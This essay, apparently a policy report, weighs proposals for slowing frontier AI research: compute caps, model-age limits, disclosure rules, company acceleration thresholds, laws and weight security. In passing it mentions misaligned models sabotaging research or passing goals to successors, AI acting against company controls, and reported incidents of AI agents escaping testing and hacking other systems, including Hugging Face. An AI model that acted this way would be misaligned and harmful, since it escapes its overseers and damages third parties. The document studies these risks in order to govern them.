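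Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a complete pacing regime would have to make up for several drawbacks. One is that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

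In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think later training might already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. They also show that companies could cheat a limit on perplexity. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

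They still support the limit because even an incomplete standard would gain time, and companies could add to it later. The strongest version would also cap research compute, so that methods did not accumulate while the limit was in place.

### Limits on using AI for AI research

The nine-month age limit lets companies train new models but makes them wait before using those models as researchers. This also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. Since customers could use a model before the company's own researchers could, the public would have more time to see what it can do.

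The rule is hard to check because auditors would have to make sure that staff did not use a newer model from another company or hide one on unrecorded machines. Larsen and colleagues also note that the rule would leave companies with a growing stock of strong models they had not yet used for research. It would therefore work better alongside compute accounts than as a replacement for them.

### China and the theft of models

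The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies catch up through loopholes in American chip controls, and authoritarian governments then shape the rules for AI and automate repression. It proposes closing the loopholes, which the United States could do while also slowing development at home.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American methods and training on the output of American models. The United States could pause for part of that year and speed up again if China came close.

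In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in research matters less than computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one). This advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would help less if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies stayed separate. Kaplan's figures also weaken the argument, since a country that can train a strong model with little compute has less need to catch up in chips.

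Moving fast would not necessarily protect America's lead over China, because companies cannot yet defend their models against a determined foreign government. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing mainly helps both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing capabilities while hurrying to improve security could increase the lead. This is a strong reply if companies use the time to improve security, but otherwise a slowdown gives China longer to catch up.

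These arguments support a pause of months more strongly than a pause of several years. The United States would need either China's agreement or a much more durable advantage in chips for a longer slowdown.

### Enforcement and competitors

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, and the companies have not yet agreed on a common limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and emphasises how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on an approach. Verified reports would help by letting each company see whether the others were keeping their word, but a law would help more because companies could not opt out.

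Companies could still cheat. Dean and Larsen concede on the proposal's website that a determined company could evade their basic accounting method, but they think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up its methods by about 16%. A cap could still work with an error that size, but a rule against training one particular dangerous model could not, because a small amount of hidden compute might be enough to train it.

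Companies also have legitimate secrets. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted information that it said could help other developers move faster. Auditors can see such material without publishing it, but the public then has to trust the auditors.

### Concentrated power

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting its leaders set the rules. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, so a freeze could protect its position. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei denies having to choose between regulation that concentrates power and AI that everyone can have, and points out that institutions such as courts can also spread power.

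That answer is incomplete unless someone other than the companies sets the limits. Amodei does want legislation and outside evaluators, and a compute cap on only the leading companies would let smaller ones catch up. The AI Futures Project argues that the race itself is the greater danger, since the winner could control the world's only superintelligent AI for months. This argument is convincing if fast automation is likely. If AI develops gradually among many companies, Karpf's worry about giving a few of them influence over the rules is more serious.

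### Lost benefits and false alarms

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Delay would also cost companies money. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies earn most from a model in the few months before competitors match it, and that each week of delay uses up part of that time.

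Most of the proposals would reduce these losses by giving customers more compute, so hospitals and laboratories could make fuller use of existing AI. A limit on all companies would also delay the competing models that reduce each model's profits. Parrack notes that serious setbacks, including failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But a limit would still make customers wait longer for better models, which might be the ones that find the cures.

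The loss from slowing or pausing is hardest to justify if automated research is still ten years away. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds it unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or create severe risks. It recommends preparing now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce bad policies such as broad bans on data centres. The think tank IFP would set danger thresholds for automated research in advance, and shift computing power and staff to applications only if a company crossed one.

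Waiting for a threshold avoids most of the harm of a false alarm. But the AI Futures Project points out that by the time everyone agrees a company has reached the Automated Coder, it may already have something more dangerous. If automation by the end of 2028 is unlikely, building the accounts and testing a small quota is clearly the better choice. A strict cap needs either a much higher probability, as the threshold rule requires, or direct evidence that the feedback loop has begun. METR's assessment provides some of that evidence, though its range of possible speed-ups is wide.

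### Where governments stand in December 2026

No major government has agreed to slow AI development. In September the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. An incident channel could help the two countries build trust, but neither has accepted inspections or a limit on development.

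On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries met that deadline, they would have a framework in late 2027, and would then have to put it into practice.

In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. According to Amodei, the White House has backed steps similar to his in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

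### What could be ready within two years

Some of these measures could start within months, and others would probably miss a deadline at the end of 2028.

| Measure | Ready by the end of 2028? | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes; Anthropic has begun | Getting every company to take part |
| Temporary US pause | Yes, if the government decides on one | Political agreement |
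| Verified compute accounts and a cap | Probably | Logging systems, and agreeing what counts as capabilities research |
| Nine-month age limit | Probably | Learning to recognise AI research in a model's activity |
| Risk ceiling | Doubtful | Training assessors and finding reliable ways to estimate risk |
| US–China limits with inspection | Doubtful | Negotiation, finding hidden chips, and installing monitoring equipment |

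If full automation happens during 2027, even a compute cap may come too late unless companies start logging their compute almost immediately. An international agreement would then have to rely on cruder methods. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily, because inspectors would have no other quick way to confirm that nobody was training a new model. If verification equipment were already in place, those chips could keep serving customers. Verification technology is therefore worth funding, even for governments that do not yet want a slowdown.

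## Disclosure rules, warning thresholds and security if the probability is high

Companies and governments can prepare for very fast AI progress without slowing it. They can show outsiders how fast research is moving, decide beforehand how much acceleration should trigger action, and make models harder to steal. Most of these measures are far less burdensome than a pause, so under the threshold rule a modest chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is enough to justify them.

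### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they could do more even with the same models.

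Outsiders also learn about changes late. On 5 November 2026, METR published its judgement of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, in those 113 days it made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

Even then, outsiders saw only a redacted version. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

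### Why companies keep the evidence secret

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

If Anthropic published the methods that sped up its research, other companies could copy them and everyone would have less time to prepare. That is a better reason for secrecy than ordinary commercial interest. But it could justify hiding almost anything that explains the speedup, including evidence about what might soon slow research down. The argument is strongest for training methods and much weaker for overall figures, such as the share of compute that goes to experiments.

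Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. METR acknowledges this risk in its own transparency proposal, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary. The proposal would cover unreleased models and let companies share sensitive material with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. Requiring companies to run certain tests, not just report results, would make it harder for them to avoid finding problems.

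Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, not only the evaluators' conclusions. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists could also contribute, and they gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators were any good, which matters because a company might otherwise choose friendly ones.

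Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will keep some evidence private.

### Outside assessors, whistleblowers and subpoenas

METR's terms for working with Anthropic changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied extensive internal data and could still make redactions, but METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether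 the findings depended on the missing material.

Under these terms, Anthropic could still decline individual requests during the assessment. A law could give accredited assessors a right to the data and require a new report every quarter.

Such reports would need few staff. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for about eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. At that rate, assessing three companies every quarter would take six or seven people, plus the time of the company staff who answered their questions. The reports would be worth the effort even if automated research were ten years away, because they would show which forecasts were going wrong, though annual reports would probably be enough in that case.

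Employees can reveal problems that a company hides from its assessors. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that the public can trust companies to follow their own rules for unreleased models. It also recommends that companies publish how they decide whether to train larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use. Whistleblower protection imposes little burden when nothing is wrong, and it also helps uncover ordinary fraud and negligence. The main danger is that someone leaks training secrets. A law can reduce this risk by protecting reports to regulators more strongly than reports to the press.

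As a faster route, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should see the full METR report and learn whatever else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know. A subpoena requires neither a new law nor the company's consent. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to issue subpoenas on AI.

A subpoena would produce documents from only one company at one time, and companies might write less down if they expected more subpoenas. It is still a reasonable way to get the redacted evidence in early 2027, when that evidence is most valuable because of the forecasts of automation that year. If automation is far off, the evidence is much less urgent, and regular reporting would be a better way to get it.

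### Metrics of research automation

Regular reports would need agreed measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, partly because benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about what AI does inside a company. The main metrics are below.

| Metric | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which parts of the work AI could take over |
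| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How AI performs against researchers under controlled conditions |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people still do research or mostly check AI's work |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to experiments, training and customers |
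| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to machines |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices that people used to make |
| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems may do inside the company |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors got past human checks |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI acts against the company's controls |

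Several of these concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people more time to check results and leaving detailed logs. It could widen the gap if AI produces more work than people can review, or if researchers stop understanding code they no longer write. If a company relied on AI for more of its major decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

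Chan and colleagues also recommend measuring safety research separately from capabilities research. Safety research is harder to score, so AI may speed it up less, and a single figure for both would hide the difference.

Companies could start with headcount, compute and capital share, which are fairly easy to collect. Logging how researchers spend their time takes more work and raises privacy concerns, and randomised trials take much more work. Governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. The easy metrics are worth collecting on any AGI timeline, partly because nobody can reconstruct a good baseline later. The more demanding ones make most sense for companies whose easy metrics are already changing quickly.

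### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Measurements are more useful when a company has said beforehand how it will respond to them. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

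In the review that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, METR also noted that the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included an updated threshold for research automation. The public version put the speed-up below twofold, while the private version said it might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

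Anthropic warned investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. Days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra personally thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

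Part of this disagreement is about how to read the threshold. METR credits AI with about 80% of the increase in pace at Anthropic. If the threshold requires the overall pace to double and most of the increase to come from AI, Anthropic seems to meet it. If AI alone has to double the pace, Anthropic falls slightly short, because 80% of the increase gives a factor of about 1.8. Karthik Tadepalli credits AI with 44%, which gives a factor of 1.44. The baselines also differ, because the policy compares the present with Anthropic's fastest earlier period, while METR's comparison period included a slow stretch.

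A threshold also works badly if a company waits for its central estimate to pass it. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a company whose pace has just doubled will report less than a doubling half the time. It would be safer to act at, for example, a 25% chance that the pace has doubled. Anthropic's private statement in August would probably have been enough to trigger action under that rule.

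### What happens once a company crosses its threshold

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that version's structure in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

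The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Crossing the acceleration threshold therefore mostly increases what Anthropic has to justify in those reports, and it does not automatically stop training. This makes a low threshold easier to defend, because a false alarm leads to little more than extra scrutiny, but a correct alarm may also change very little.

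OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in their 2025 frameworks.

| Company and framework | Lower or separate warning level | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | AI equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
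| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | AI has substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the 2020–24 rate | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's framework had the firmest response to full automation, a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for that level. But its threshold of a fivefold pace is a very late warning. With Greenblatt's numbers, reaching it would take a labour uplift of about 34, beyond the range in which he trusts his formula. Google DeepMind's framework linked its thresholds mainly to stronger security. An acceleration could meet Anthropic's threshold and Google's lower one but still be far from OpenAI's upper one, so a common definition would make the companies' warnings much easier to compare.

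### What the law requires by the end of 2028

Company policies are voluntary, but several laws now make parts of them compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describes the EU's powers.

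| Law | Start | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers |
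| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers |

None of these rules directly requires a company to report that its research has doubled in speed. California's come closest, because large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Anthropic's warning that it might soon meet its threshold instead reached the public through a document for investors, a route available only when a company sells shares.

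GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This made the laws easier for companies to accept. But where a law mostly requires a company to publish and follow its own framework, the company can change its obligations by rewriting the framework, as Anthropic did in February.

The laws may also miss some important models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports that most of the company's 2026 models used fewer. The company still has general duties if it has trained any model above that threshold, but requirements that apply model by model could miss equally capable models below it.

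The audits in Illinois will probably come too late for a two-year timeline. If AI takes over research during 2027, the first audit will happen afterwards. Annual audits are also infrequent for technology moving this fast. At its recent rate of growth, the time horizon METR measures would increase about tenfold between audits. Bringing the audits forward to 2027 would mean using methods that nobody has tested properly. If timelines are long, that is a real but modest drawback, because auditors would learn from the first attempts.

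New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's recent bill for compute and infrastructure is close to $40 billion a year, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion.

The EU's powers are the strongest of the four, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover research inside companies. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption protects the testing in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems. If they are right, the law might not apply to a model that a company uses only to develop its next one. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to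 open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Those cases could settle how far the exemption reaches, though perhaps not before 2028. Lawmakers could settle it sooner by stating that the law covers models in wide internal use, which would be worth doing no matter when AGI arrives.

### Protecting model weights and training methods

A thief could steal an AI company's model weights or its training methods. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are enough to run the model. Another company or country could use the methods to build its own model and then improve it.

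Weights are easier to protect because the files are large. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company limits traffic leaving the computers that hold the model to one megabyte a second, copying it out takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The company can also keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and described five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

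Limiting traffic does almost nothing to protect methods, because a description of an important improvement might fit on a page and hundreds of employees may know it. Protecting methods requires vetting staff, dividing information among teams and restricting what people can discuss, which makes research slower and less pleasant. Kaplan found that Anthropic trained strong models with relatively little compute, which also makes its methods more valuable to a thief, who would need fewer chips to use them.

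Basic protection for model weights is worth its cost on any timeline because companies already have to guard against competitors and criminals. Defending against a determined government is much more expensive. A company that expects automated research in ten years could reasonably build up to that level of security, but one that expects it in 2027 or 2028 has to begin now because secure buildings and hardware take years to finish. In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR suggested preparing to require stronger information security once models pass a certain capability level. That would avoid burdening developers of weaker models, but the government would need to set the level low enough for companies to finish the work before they automate research.

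Security can conflict with disclosure. Each assessor with staff-level access is another person a foreign government could target, so assessors need the same vetting and secure equipment as employees. Publishing the pace of progress or the share of compute used for experiments is much less risky, since a competitor can't train a model from those figures.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes methods public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could also run the same experiments as the companies' researchers. This openness would remove most of the reason to steal methods, and governments could spot dangerous research early. But it makes sense only as part of the plan's agreement with China. Without that agreement, a company that published everything would help its competitors go faster.

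### Government readiness

Governments will get little from confidential reports if they have nobody who can interpret them. METR's 2025 advice included measuring how far leading AI developers and other critical industries had automated their research and come to rely on AI. METR also suggested preparing rules that would require developers to report large training runs and submit the largest projects to outside oversight. A government could draft these rules now and bring them into force only if the evidence justified them.

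The government should also decide who acts on a warning. If a company reported next spring that AI had tripled its pace of research, officials would need to know which agency could inspect the company, whom that agency should inform and what it could order the company to do. A small team can work this out in a few months, but hiring people with the right skills and security clearances can take much longer, so hiring should start first.

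This preparation is among the easiest to justify if timelines are long, because AI is already causing incidents that governments have to understand. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR president Chris Painter told a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Officials who could investigate such an attack could also understand a report on research acceleration.
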